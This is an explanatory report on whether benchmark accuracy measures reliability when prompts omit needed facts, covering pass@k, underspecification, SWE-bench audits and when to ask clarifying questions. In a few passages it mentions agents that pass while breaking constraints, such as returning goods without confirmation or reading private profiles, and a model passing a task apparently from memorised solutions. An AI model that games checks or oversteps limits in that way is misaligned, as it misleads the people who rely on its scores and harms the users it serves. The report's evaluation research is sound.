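# Is benchmark accuracy a valid measure of reliability when the prompt leaves out information the answer depends on?

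## Accuracy, reliability and validity: the terms of the question

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the responses. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), researchers use the scores to track progress, and buyers use them to choose between products. The most common score is accuracy, the share of tasks on which a system's response matches the answer that the benchmark's author fixed in advance.

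Accuracy is easy to interpret when each task contains everything its answer depends on. Some tasks, however, leave out a fact or preference that would change the answer. A system can still be marked correct on such a task if it happens to make the same assumption as the task's author. Whether a score earned partly in this way is good evidence of reliability depends largely on what "accuracy", "reliability" and "valid" mean.

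### How benchmarks mark answers

An item is a single question or problem in a benchmark, and a trial is one attempt at it. These terms follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Each item has a reference answer, which is the answer or end state that the benchmark marks as correct.

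The simplest way to compare a response with the reference answer is exact matching, in which a program checks whether the two are the same. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, the system writes a short answer and gets the mark if it equals the stored one. Exact matching is also the most common method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used it at least in part.

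Programming benchmarks need a looser check, because two different programs can do the same job. They run the submitted code against a set of tests and mark it correct if the tests pass. Benchmarks for agents, systems that take many steps and use tools such as databases or web browsers, often check the final state of the agent's environment. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and changes orders or bookings. A program then compares the final database with a single goal database and checks that the agent's messages contained certain required facts.

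This kind of marking works only if each task has a single acceptable outcome. Yao and colleagues give the example of a simulated customer whose instructions do not mention a preferred payment method. The customer might name different methods in different trials, and the final database would then differ even if the agent made no mistake. To prevent this, they ran a trial, read the record, made the customer's instructions more specific, and repeated the process until they were certain that no ambiguity remained.

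Accuracy is the share of items on which the response matches the reference answer or passes its tests. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that people use this number to measure both benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the set, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider margins of error. Both use the same marking of each item, so a larger or better-drawn sample does not change what a mark of "correct" means.

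NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, adopts an international standard that defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". These are the same for a sum in arithmetic, but a task with a missing fact may have an accepted value and no true value until somebody supplies the fact.

### The quick pit stops

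Suppose a database of motor races records how long each car spent in each pit stop, and an analyst asks an AI system to count the "quick pit stops". Neither the request nor the database defines how short a stop must be to count as quick. The example comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), which removes needed information from programming and database tasks to see whether agents will ask for it.

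The difficulty appears in an invented example where the database holds ten stops, of 20.9, 21.6, 22.3, 22.8, 23.4, 23.9, 24.5, 25.2, 27.0 and 31.8 seconds.

| "Quick" means under | Number of quick stops |
|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 2 |
| 23 seconds | 4 |
| 24 seconds | 6 |
| 25 seconds | 7 |
| 30 seconds | 9 |

Each number in the right-hand column is correct for its own limit, but the benchmark stores only one reference answer. If its author had a limit of 24 seconds in mind, the reference answer is six. That limit is then the hidden value, the fact that determines the intended answer but is missing from the prompt.

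A system that writes a faultless database query but sets the limit for "quick" at 23 seconds returns four and fails the item, while one that picks 24 seconds, for no better reason, returns six and passes. A limit of 24.3 seconds also returns six, so a program that compares only the final numbers would pass a system whose rule differs from the author's. To prevent an extreme form of this problem, Trinh and colleagues required every reference query to return a non-empty result, because otherwise any wrong query that returned nothing could pass as correct. A system that asks how many seconds count as quick has not produced a count, so it gets no credit under plain accuracy marking if nobody is there to answer.

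### Repeated trials: pass@k and pass^k

A language model's output is partly random, so the same system can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two measures account for this. Pass@k is the share of items that a system solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves on all k. Researchers in code generation settled on pass@k because a programmer with good tests can generate many attempts and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the system gets one attempt per customer and every attempt has to succeed.

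Both measures can be estimated by running an item n times and counting the successes, c. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways of choosing k things from n. Then, for that item:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average of these values over all items. If a system solves an item in seven of ten trials, then with k = 3 there are 120 ways to pick three of those trials. Only one pick contains no successes, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%. Thirty-five picks contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%. With k = 1, both measures equal accuracy averaged over trials, which is 70% here. In practice, accuracy can be much higher than pass^k. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

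Pass^k is a stricter test than accuracy and closer to what a user cares about. It still does not solve the problem with the pit stops, because the hidden value stays the same from trial to trial. A system that always assumes 24 seconds, for no reason, gets a perfect pass^k on that item, while one that always assumes 23 seconds scores zero even on pass@k.

### Two meanings of reliability

Engineers and test designers mean different things by "reliability", and this report uses the engineers' sense. NIST, following the same international standard, defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given period and "under given conditions".

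Under this definition, someone has to specify the requirement and the conditions before reliability can be measured. In the pit-stop example, the requirement is to give the count that the particular analyst wants or, failing that, to ask a question that lets the analyst specify it. The conditions include analysts meaning different things by "quick". A system that always assumes 24 seconds meets the requirement only for analysts who mean 24 seconds. NIST accordingly wants test sets to represent the expected conditions of use, which include incomplete requests if these are common in real use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, none of which they take to follow from raw capability.

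In educational and psychological testing, by contrast, reliability is a property of the scores. The US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines it as the degree to which scores stay consistent when testers repeat the same procedure. "Score consistency" is a clearer name for this, and it leaves "reliability" free for the engineers' sense. A system can be unreliable in the engineers' sense and still get consistent scores. A benchmark that gives a system 75% every week has excellent score consistency, even if a third of those marks came from guesses that would let users down.

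### Validity, and what makes a proxy good

Nobody can observe a system's reliability directly before it goes into use, so people infer it from a proxy such as accuracy. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of another, on the assumption that the two move together. For example, the width of a tree's rings is a proxy for past rainfall. It works when rainfall is the main cause of the tree's growth, but it misleads for a tree beside a river, which may grow well in a dry year.

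Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct, the thing the test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or reliability. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure traits such as personality that nobody can check directly. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, and either can fail to represent it well. GSM8K, for example, uses school word problems and exact matching to represent multi-step mathematical reasoning, but a system that had memorised the problems would score well and show little about reasoning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that choosing automated scoring tends to favour whatever is easy to score automatically over the construct that the evaluator cares about.

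The river in the tree-ring example causes what test designers call construct-irrelevant variance, which NCME defines as differences in scores that come from extraneous factors and so distort what the scores mean. On an item like the pit stops, systems' scores differ partly because some systems usually make the same assumption as the item's author and others don't. Whether that factor is extraneous depends on what the score is supposed to show. Agreement with the author is at least some evidence of how well a system guesses what a typical person means, but it is mostly an accident if the score is supposed to show how dependably the system serves people who mean different things. NCME defines validity as the support that evidence and theory give to a specific interpretation of a score for a given use. Accuracy is therefore neither valid nor invalid in itself, and the claim in dispute is that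 high accuracy shows high reliability even where prompts leave things out.

### The argument against accuracy

The case against that claim rests on four premises, the last of which draws the consequence of the others.

1. Some instructions do not fix their answer. The request to count quick pit stops leaves several different counts open, given everything the system can see or look up. How often this happens in the benchmarks people rely on is a matter of fact, and one that varies between benchmarks. The repeated rewriting that Yao and colleagues had to do suggests that such gaps arise easily, even when authors set out to avoid them.

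2. Accuracy marking credits a match however the system reached it. Trinh and colleagues object that existing benchmarks give the same score to an agent that guesses an unstated requirement correctly and to an agent that would have checked with the user first. *A Reliability Test for Ambiguous Instructions*, an essay from the research organisation TAIRC, likewise objects that passing such an answer rewards guessing. The problem reaches beyond missing information: Yao and colleagues concede that an agent in their benchmark can return a customer's goods without the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy demands, and still get full marks.

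3. Matches of this kind fail when the hidden value differs. An analyst who means "under 22 seconds" wants the answer two, and the system that always assumes 24 seconds returns six, possibly with no sign that it assumed anything. Trinh and colleagues call success without asking "fragile and unreproducible". How fragile it is depends on how much people vary. If nearly every analyst meant 24 seconds, the assumption would hold up well in use.

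4. Accuracy can therefore overstate reliability, or rank systems in the wrong order. Imagine one system that always assumes 24 seconds and another that asks for the limit and then counts correctly. On a benchmark where nobody answers questions, the first scores higher on the pit-stop item. In an office of analysts with different limits in mind, the second gives more of them the count they wanted.

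The word "can" matters in that last step because the size of the error depends on how many items have gaps, how often a system's guesses match the author's, and how far users differ from the author and from one another. It also depends on how much harm a mistake does, since, as NIST notes, some kinds of failure are more harmful than others. A wrong count of pit stops is a nuisance, but the same kind of silent assumption about the eligibility rules for a public benefit could cost someone money they are owed.

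The main opposing view is that a good system should be able to work out what people leave unsaid, because people constantly omit what a sensible listener can infer. On this view, a system whose assumptions match the author's has shown a real skill that should count towards its score, and a system that asked about every omission would be nearly useless.

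## When an instruction does not determine its answer

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open more than one materially different answer, given the information the system has or can look up. Differences that no user would care about, such as the name of a variable inside a working program, are not material. An instruction is also not underspecified if the system can look up the missing information. For example, an analyst's request to count the quick pit stops would have a single answer if a file on the analyst's computer defined a quick stop as one under 24 seconds and the system could open that file.

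Let V be the set of answers that satisfy the instruction and agree with everything else the system can find out. The instruction is fully specified if V contains one answer, underspecified if V contains several materially different answers, and contradictory if V is empty. *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (2026), a formal account of how tasks can be ill-posed, uses "underdetermination" when a task has several incompatible answers and "internal inconsistency" when it has none.

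*QuestBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning problems with missing facts, applies the same idea to variables. Each problem consists of variables, the constraints that link them, the values already known and a target variable to solve for. A set of unknown variables is "sufficient" if learning their values would determine the target. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) measures a problem's degree of underspecification by k, the size of the smallest sufficient set. The pit-stop request has k = 1, because knowing the limit is enough to determine the count. If the analyst had also failed to say which race, k would be 2. Because k only counts missing facts, it does not indicate how much harm a wrong guess would do.

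Some tasks have no single correct answer, even when the prompt leaves nothing out. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) discusses tasks where no fixed objective standard determines success, such as turning a written description into a diagram. Several diagrams may be equally valid, and a user who answered every question about the description might still accept any of them. The pit-stop request is different because one number from the analyst would determine the answer.

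### Ambiguity, missing facts, contradictions and things to look up

Ambiguous wording has more than one meaning. "Tell me about the source of Nile" could refer to the river or to a board game of that name. A question with missing information is clearly worded but leaves out a needed fact, such as the year in "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" Both examples come from *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of ambiguous questions.

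When requirements contradict each other, no answer can satisfy them all. An analyst might ask for the pit stops sorted from fastest to slowest, with the 31.8-second stop at the top, even though that stop was the slowest. A system that produces a list anyway has dropped one of the two requirements. If the system is allowed to drop one, several lists are possible, and the missing information is which requirement the analyst would rather give up.

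In the remaining kind of omission, the system can find the missing information in files or through tools. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with company records, includes a question about a customer's service credit. The contract shows a credit of 0, but the correct figure is 15 percent, which an agent can work out by combining the contract with support tickets and a remark stored in another system. The benchmark checks that the data allow exactly one answer, so by the definition above this question is hard but not underspecified, and an agent that answers 0 has not searched far enough.

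Web search doesn't always make up for information missing from a prompt. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online communities and rewrote each one to state what the user had left out. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the rewritten ones. Web search raised its score on the originals to only about 55.6%, since searching helps little when the model has misunderstood what the user wants. However, the rewritten questions also described things shown in the pictures, so part of the gain came from the model having less to interpret.

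Zhang and colleagues' 2024 classification has eight categories in three groups. One group covers conflicts between the question and the model's knowledge, with categories for unfamiliar names and contradictions. Another covers language, with categories for words that have several meanings and sentences that lack context, such as "When did he land on the moon?" The largest group covers missing details about who, when, where or what.

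The classification suited chatbots that answered from memory, and parts of it fit the definition above poorly. Its example of an unfamiliar name is a request for the price of a "Samsung Chromecast". This is a problem only for a model that does not recognise the product, so the same question could count as ambiguous for one model and clear for another. Its example of a contradiction is a labelling puzzle. "The critic is in the restaurant" is labelled X, "The butterfly is in the river" is labelled Y, and the model has to label "The boar is in the theatre". X could mean that the subject is human or that the place is indoors. Both rules fit the examples, but the first gives Y for the boar and the second gives X. The puzzle therefore has two possible answers, whereas a real contradiction would have none.

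### Goal, context and limits on action

For an agent that can change files or send messages, it also matters which part of the task the gap affects. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separate the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (the inputs and surroundings it needs) and the constraints (what it may do along the way). They took 48 computer tasks and, for each of these parts, wrote one version that makes the part ambiguous and one that leaves out information about it. The first two rows of the table below summarise their examples, and the other two are invented examples that extend the same tasks.

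| | Goal: count the lines in a file | Context: write a sales report | Limits on action: prepare a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | Asks for a suitable summary of the file | Refers to the available sources | Forbids clearly secret material but describes tools that open profiles as resources for the task |
| Missing information | Names the file but not what to produce | Does not say which source is authoritative or how to submit the report | Does not mention that any material is off limits |
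| Contradictory requirements | Asks for a single number and for a separate count per chapter | Names two conflicting sources and requires the report to match both | Forbids opening profiles but requires a detail found only there |
| Repairable omission | A template in the folder shows the expected output | A note in the folder names the authoritative source | A policy file lists the forbidden material |

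Missing constraints, in the right-hand column, are the hardest to handle when marking for accuracy. An agent that does not know about a restriction can read someone's private profile and still produce a perfect schedule, whereas an agent with an unclear goal will often produce something visibly different from the reference answer. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore check separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it kept to the constraints.

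Instructions also differ in how much information they leave out and what kind. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers DevOps, the work of deploying and running software, where an agent may be able to delete a live database. It includes 69 kinds of task, each with 32 versions that combine four levels of how clearly the user states the intended action, four levels of how precisely the user identifies the target, and two levels of "blast radius", which is how far the effects of an action could spread. *LHAW* (2026), which deliberately removes information from long tasks, treats missing inputs and missing context as separate categories.

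### Varying the missing value

To test whether an instruction is underspecified, the tester identifies the missing value and lists every value it could take that fits the instruction and everything the system can look up. The tester then works out the correct answer for each value. If the answers differ, the instruction is underspecified.

In the pit-stop example, the limit could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 30 seconds, and the correct count ranges from two to nine depending on the limit, so the request fails the test. Suppose the analyst had said that "quick" means under 24 seconds "or maybe 24.5". The exact limit would still be missing, but it would not matter because every limit in that range gives a count of six. The limit also does not matter if the analyst asks only for the fastest stop.

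Most disputes about the result will concern the legal range, meaning the values the tester accepts for the missing information. Almost any ordinary request is underspecified if the tester admits every conceivable value, such as an analyst meaning "under five seconds", and almost none is if the tester admits only the most common meaning. A sensible range contains the values that actual users might mean, which depends on the users and can't be determined from the prompt. Under such a range, many omissions that people fill without noticing won't make a request underspecified.

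*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) pairs each prompt with two possible hidden values, chosen so that the same answer is right under one and wrong under the other. This is harder to do for programming tasks because the missing value may be a design choice, such as what a function should return in an unusual case, and changing it means writing a second correct program.

The test also works only on gaps that somebody has noticed. When benchmark authors remove a fact on purpose, as Trinh and colleagues did, they know what is missing and can write scoring rules that give credit for asking about it. Authors who overlook a gap believe the item has one answer, so they mark every other response wrong, including a question about the missing fact.

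### Overlooked gaps in question-answering benchmarks

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) estimates how common overlooked gaps in the questions are in question-answering benchmarks. Its title is a question from Natural Questions, a widely used benchmark. The question leaves open which championship is meant, what "richest" means and what date applies. The reference answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, a club that has played in the English division called the Championship, and got no credit.

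Checking thousands of questions by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used a language model to classify them as fully specified or underspecified. They gave ten models the same instructions and compared the results with existing human labels. Qwen3-4B, a small model, did best. It agreed with the labels on 71% of 855 questions from earlier datasets, including CLAMBER, and on 77% of another 150 that one of the researchers, a specialist in formal linguistics, had checked by hand.

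They then applied the classifier to 3,824 questions from four benchmarks. It flagged 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of research. The rates for Natural Questions and HotpotQA fell in between. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both did significantly worse on the flagged questions in all four sets.

These percentages are rough. The classifier disagrees with human labels on a quarter of questions, so it will flag some that are fully specified. If it wrongly flagged only one in ten of the fully specified questions in TriviaQA, more than half of its flags there would be mistakes. Some of the published examples also seem to have problems other than missing information. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer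 born in 1811. The classifier flagged it because accounts of the father's death differ, but a good researcher could probably find the intended disease, typhoid. A TriviaQA question asks who wrote "The Wedding March" (or "Here Comes The Bride"), wrongly treating Mendelssohn's piece and Wagner's as the same one. The classifier was also given only the questions, without the passages that HotpotQA supplies, which might have settled some of the doubts.

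Underspecified questions might also be harder for unrelated reasons, for example because they concern obscure facts. To separate the two explanations, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle had a language model rewrite each flagged question to be fully specified without changing the reference answer. GPT-4o and Gemini each answered the questions that the other had rewritten. The F1 scores below measure, in percent, the word overlap between a response and the reference answer.

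| Flagged questions from | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

The scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons. Gemini's score fell on TriviaQA, though it rose when another language model judged whether the answers were right.

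Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle call the experiment an upper-bound analysis because the rewriting model was given the reference answer. It was told to write a question that this answer would settle "without dispute", so it could always choose the reading that the question's author intended. An ordinary user, or a system that asks a clarifying question, would not always recover as much. The rewriting model could also have made a question easier by adding a clue. The researchers checked for this by measuring word overlap between questions and answers, which remained low after rewriting. That rules out the most obvious clues, but a question can strongly hint at its answer without sharing any words with it. They acknowledge that a fuller human review might have caught rewrites that had become too easy. The gains are therefore an upper limit on what better wording could recover, and only part of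 them is due to the missing information.

### The audits of SWE-bench

Programming benchmarks have received closer scrutiny because engineers can compare each task with its tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real bug report or feature request that the project's developers had already resolved. An AI system receives the report or request along with the project's code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests, which the developers wrote for their own solution.

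The developers wrote those tests to check one particular change, often after a discussion that the bug report does not include. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The tests require the program to warn that the setting is obsolete, in exactly the words the developers later agreed on. The bug report does not mention a warning, and a system that made the setting work would fail the tests.

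OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task on how vague the report was and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these and other reasons, and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. The screening was deliberately strict. One severe rating out of three was enough to remove a task, so the percentages probably overstate how many tasks were unusable.

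GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in the new set with the best supporting software OpenAI tried, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Some of the rise came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed nearly impossible tasks.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of progress in AI programming, and it still had the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

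- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One task required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault, while the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of faults.

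OpenAI had chosen tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A system that failed all of these and solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken too. This time the reviewers treated ambiguity as reasonable if a system could resolve it by studying nearby code, and distinguished it from requirements that nobody could have inferred. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow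 tests.

### Gaps that the tests never reach

In the SWE-bench examples, the tests enforce something that the prompt leaves out. A prompt can also have a gap that no test covers, and nobody is likely to notice it until somebody writes more tests. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write additional tests for solutions that had already passed the existing tests in several programming benchmarks. They kept only the tests that the benchmark's own reference solution passed.

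One task in DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks written from scratch, requires a change to a window that displays a running log. The change includes a flag that indicates whether the window is "following the end" of the log, but the prompt does not define the flag. It could mean only that the newest entries are in view, or also that automatic scrolling is on. The two readings differ only when the newest entries are in view and automatic scrolling is off. In that case, the reference solution sets the flag to false, while all 30 of the AI solutions that the researchers examined set it to true.

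Another task is to write a monitor that declares a website recovered after a set number of successful checks. The prompt doesn't specify whether the monitor resets its count of successes to zero before or after it announces the recovery. When two successes are required, the reference solution reports a count of zero and all seven AI solutions report two.

The official tests checked neither point, so all 37 solutions had passed. The added tests follow the reference solution and would have failed all of them for choosing a reading that the prompt allows. Yao, Wang and colleagues did not count these as failures, and recommended adding a sentence to each prompt. But a benchmark author who bases stricter tests on the reference solution, without checking it against the prompt, can easily turn a harmless gap into the kind of unfair test that OpenAI found.

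Yao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 29 of the 113 DeepSWE prompts (26%) contain at least one ambiguous requirement. They count a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt does not state it and more than half of the models with passing solutions usually leave it out. They recognise that this rule is imperfect. Models may understand a requirement but skip it because training did not reward untested behaviour, or they may all misread a clear prompt in the same way.

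### Errors in both directions

Most of the faults that the SWE-bench audits found make systems look worse than they are, because the tests reject work that does what the prompt asked. Scores also rose after Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle rewrote their questions, which suggests that underspecified questions understate what systems can do. Taken alone, this evidence might suggest that underspecified items only make a benchmark stricter, which would make a high score more impressive.

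The same items can also raise a score. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a remark that the setting may have appeared in a later version of the software, so the model probably passed because its training data contained the published solution or notes about it. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in the models' training data.

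Weak tests are a separate problem that also raises scores. Yao, Wang and colleagues found that 34.4% of the passing solutions they audited broke some requirement of the task. Removing those solutions lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

How much underspecified items affect a system's score depends on how often its assumptions match the benchmark author's. Suppose a benchmark has 80 fully specified items and 20 underspecified ones, and systems A and B each solve 56 of the 80. If A's assumptions match the author's on 16 of the other 20 items and B's match on four, A scores 72% and B scores 60%. Correcting both scores by the same amount would leave the 12-point gap, even though both systems solved the same number of fully specified items.

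## How accuracy marking rewards a lucky match

Suppose 100 analysts send an AI system the same prompt, asking it to count the quick stops among the same ten pit stops. Sixty of them use "quick" to mean under 24 seconds, thirty mean under 23 and ten mean under 22. A benchmark author turns the requests into 100 items and stores the count each analyst wanted (six, four or two). Because the prompts are identical, a system cannot tell from them which analyst it is serving.

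The proportions are invented, but they give the hidden value a probability distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We can use this to calculate the expected score for each way of handling the missing information.

### The best policy without asking

A system that never asks has to assume one of the limits each time. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of analysts who mean each limit, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the shares of attempts on which the system assumes it. If the system otherwise counts correctly, its expected accuracy is

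accuracy = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃

Since the q's add up to 1, the result is a weighted average of the p's and cannot exceed the largest p. The system reaches that maximum by always assuming the most likely limit, 24 seconds. It then answers "six" every time and scores 60%.

The same reasoning works for any number of possible values. A system that doesn't ask for the missing information can be no more accurate than the probability of the most likely answer. Values that lead to the same answer, such as 24 and 24.3 seconds, count together. If the system also makes mistakes, its score falls in proportion. A system whose queries are correct only 90% of the time would score 54% instead of 60%.

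A lucky match is therefore most likely when one value is much more common than the others. If a gap had 50 equally likely answers, the best silent policy would score only 2%. Trinh and colleagues use this in their benchmark by rejecting any gap that a system could fill by guessing or searching. They keep a task only if models that cannot ask questions solve it at most 5% of the time. Gaps that a benchmark's author has overlooked don't get this check.

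### Guessing over repeated trials

The table compares five systems on the 100 items. The last two systems ask which limit the analyst means, but only one gets a reply.

| System | Accuracy | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes 24 seconds | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Picks a limit at random with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 46% | 79% | 14% |
| Picks each limit equally often | 33% | 70% | 4% |
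| Asks, and the test allows no reply | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks, gets the limit and counts correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first system succeeds on every trial of 60 items and fails on every trial of the other 40, so all three measures are 60%. The second has an accuracy of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. Its chance of at least one success in three trials is 1 − 0.4³ on the items where the analyst means 24 seconds, 1 − 0.7³ where the analyst means 23, and 1 − 0.9³ where the analyst means 22. Weighting these by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 79%. Pass^3 requires all three guesses to be right, so it is 0.6⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.1⁴, or 14%.

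Pass@k gives too much credit to varied guessing. The system that picks each limit equally often has the worst accuracy of the three that guess, yet it beats the best silent policy on pass@3. A system that remembered its earlier attempts and tried the three limits in turn would score 100%. The pass@k formula excludes that system because it assumes, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, that every attempt is an independent draw from the model's possible outputs. Random guessing meets this assumption, so its pass@k score still benefits from the variation.

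A lucky match becomes more likely as k grows. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, warns that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct solution by luck, and recommends values between 2 and 32. That range may be low enough for mathematics problems with many possible answers. But when there are only three plausible limits, the second system in the table already reaches 99.7% at k = 32.

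Pass^k detects varied guessing, as the drop to 14% shows, but not constant guessing. The first system scores 60%, 60% and 60%, the same as a system that understands 60 fully specified tasks and reliably fails another 40.

Some unsupported answers vary when the question is repeated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for the same doctoral dissertation, all wrong, so anyone who asked twice would have become suspicious. But constant errors are common too. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA. He called a model's behaviour on a question consistent if it took at most two different sequences of actions across the ten runs. By that measure, 61% of the errors made by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were consistent, compared with 25% for Meta's older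 Llama 3.1 70B. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because a vote cannot correct an error that most of the runs share.

Rewording the question doesn't necessarily expose errors either. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found high agreement across variants of the same question in 60% of 2,014 errors. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants.

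Neither study was designed to test missing information, and Mehta's error counts include some correct answers that the marking program rejected for their spelling. The studies do show that agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer has support. It is even weaker evidence when the prompt is underspecified, because a model that always makes the same guess is never marked wrong if that guess matches the reference answer. A tester can expose the guess only by changing the hidden value while keeping the prompt the same, as *Why Didn't It Check?* does.

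### The same system with different users

Suppose the system that always assumes 24 seconds moves to another office, where 20 analysts in 100 mean 24 seconds, 70 mean 23 and 10 mean 22. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, although neither the system nor the wording of the request has changed. The system that picks at random with its old probabilities falls less, from 46% to 34%, and is now the more accurate of the two. The system that asks and gets a reply stays at 100%.

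*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) contains a real example of this change. In its block-building game, language models built structures from the instructions of two simulated speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Some instructions left out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker might ask for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" beside it, without giving its height. The natural assumption is that the yellow stack is also three blocks high.

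Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which 12 are incomplete. Pia leaves something out only when the natural assumption is right, but that assumption is wrong for 8 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. A system that builds perfectly and always makes the natural assumption would therefore get all 20 of Pia's instructions right and 12 of Lisa's, and it would score 100% on a benchmark containing only Pia's.

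The models usually made this assumption. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 followed it on 98% of Pia's incomplete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 on 92.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.8%. After each structure they learned what the speaker had wanted, so they could adapt, and they did report less confidence when Lisa left something out. But when Bila and colleagues let them ask questions for a small penalty, they used that knowledge poorly. Some questioned both speakers too often, and some guessed when they should have asked.

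### When to answer without asking

Asking a clarifying question takes up the user's time and delays the work. Whether a system should ask depends on how likely its best guess is to be right and on the consequences of guessing right or wrong.

Let g be the gain from a right answer, l the loss from a wrong one and c the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the system's best guess is right. Answering immediately has an expected value of

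pg − (1 − p)l

Asking first has a value of g − c, provided that the user replies correctly and the system then solves the task. Answering is at least as good as asking when

pg − (1 − p)l ≥ g − c

Adding l to both sides gives p(g + l) ≥ g + l − c, and dividing by g + l gives

p ≥ 1 − c/(g + l)

The difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one is g + l, so c/(g + l) is the burden of asking a question as a fraction of what is at stake. In the first office, where the most likely limit has a probability of 0.6, answering without asking makes sense only if that fraction is at least 0.4. It might be that high when a busy analyst wants a trivial count. For a request about someone's eligibility for a benefit, with g = 1, l = 9 and c = 0.5, the system should ask unless its answer has at least a 95% chance of being right.

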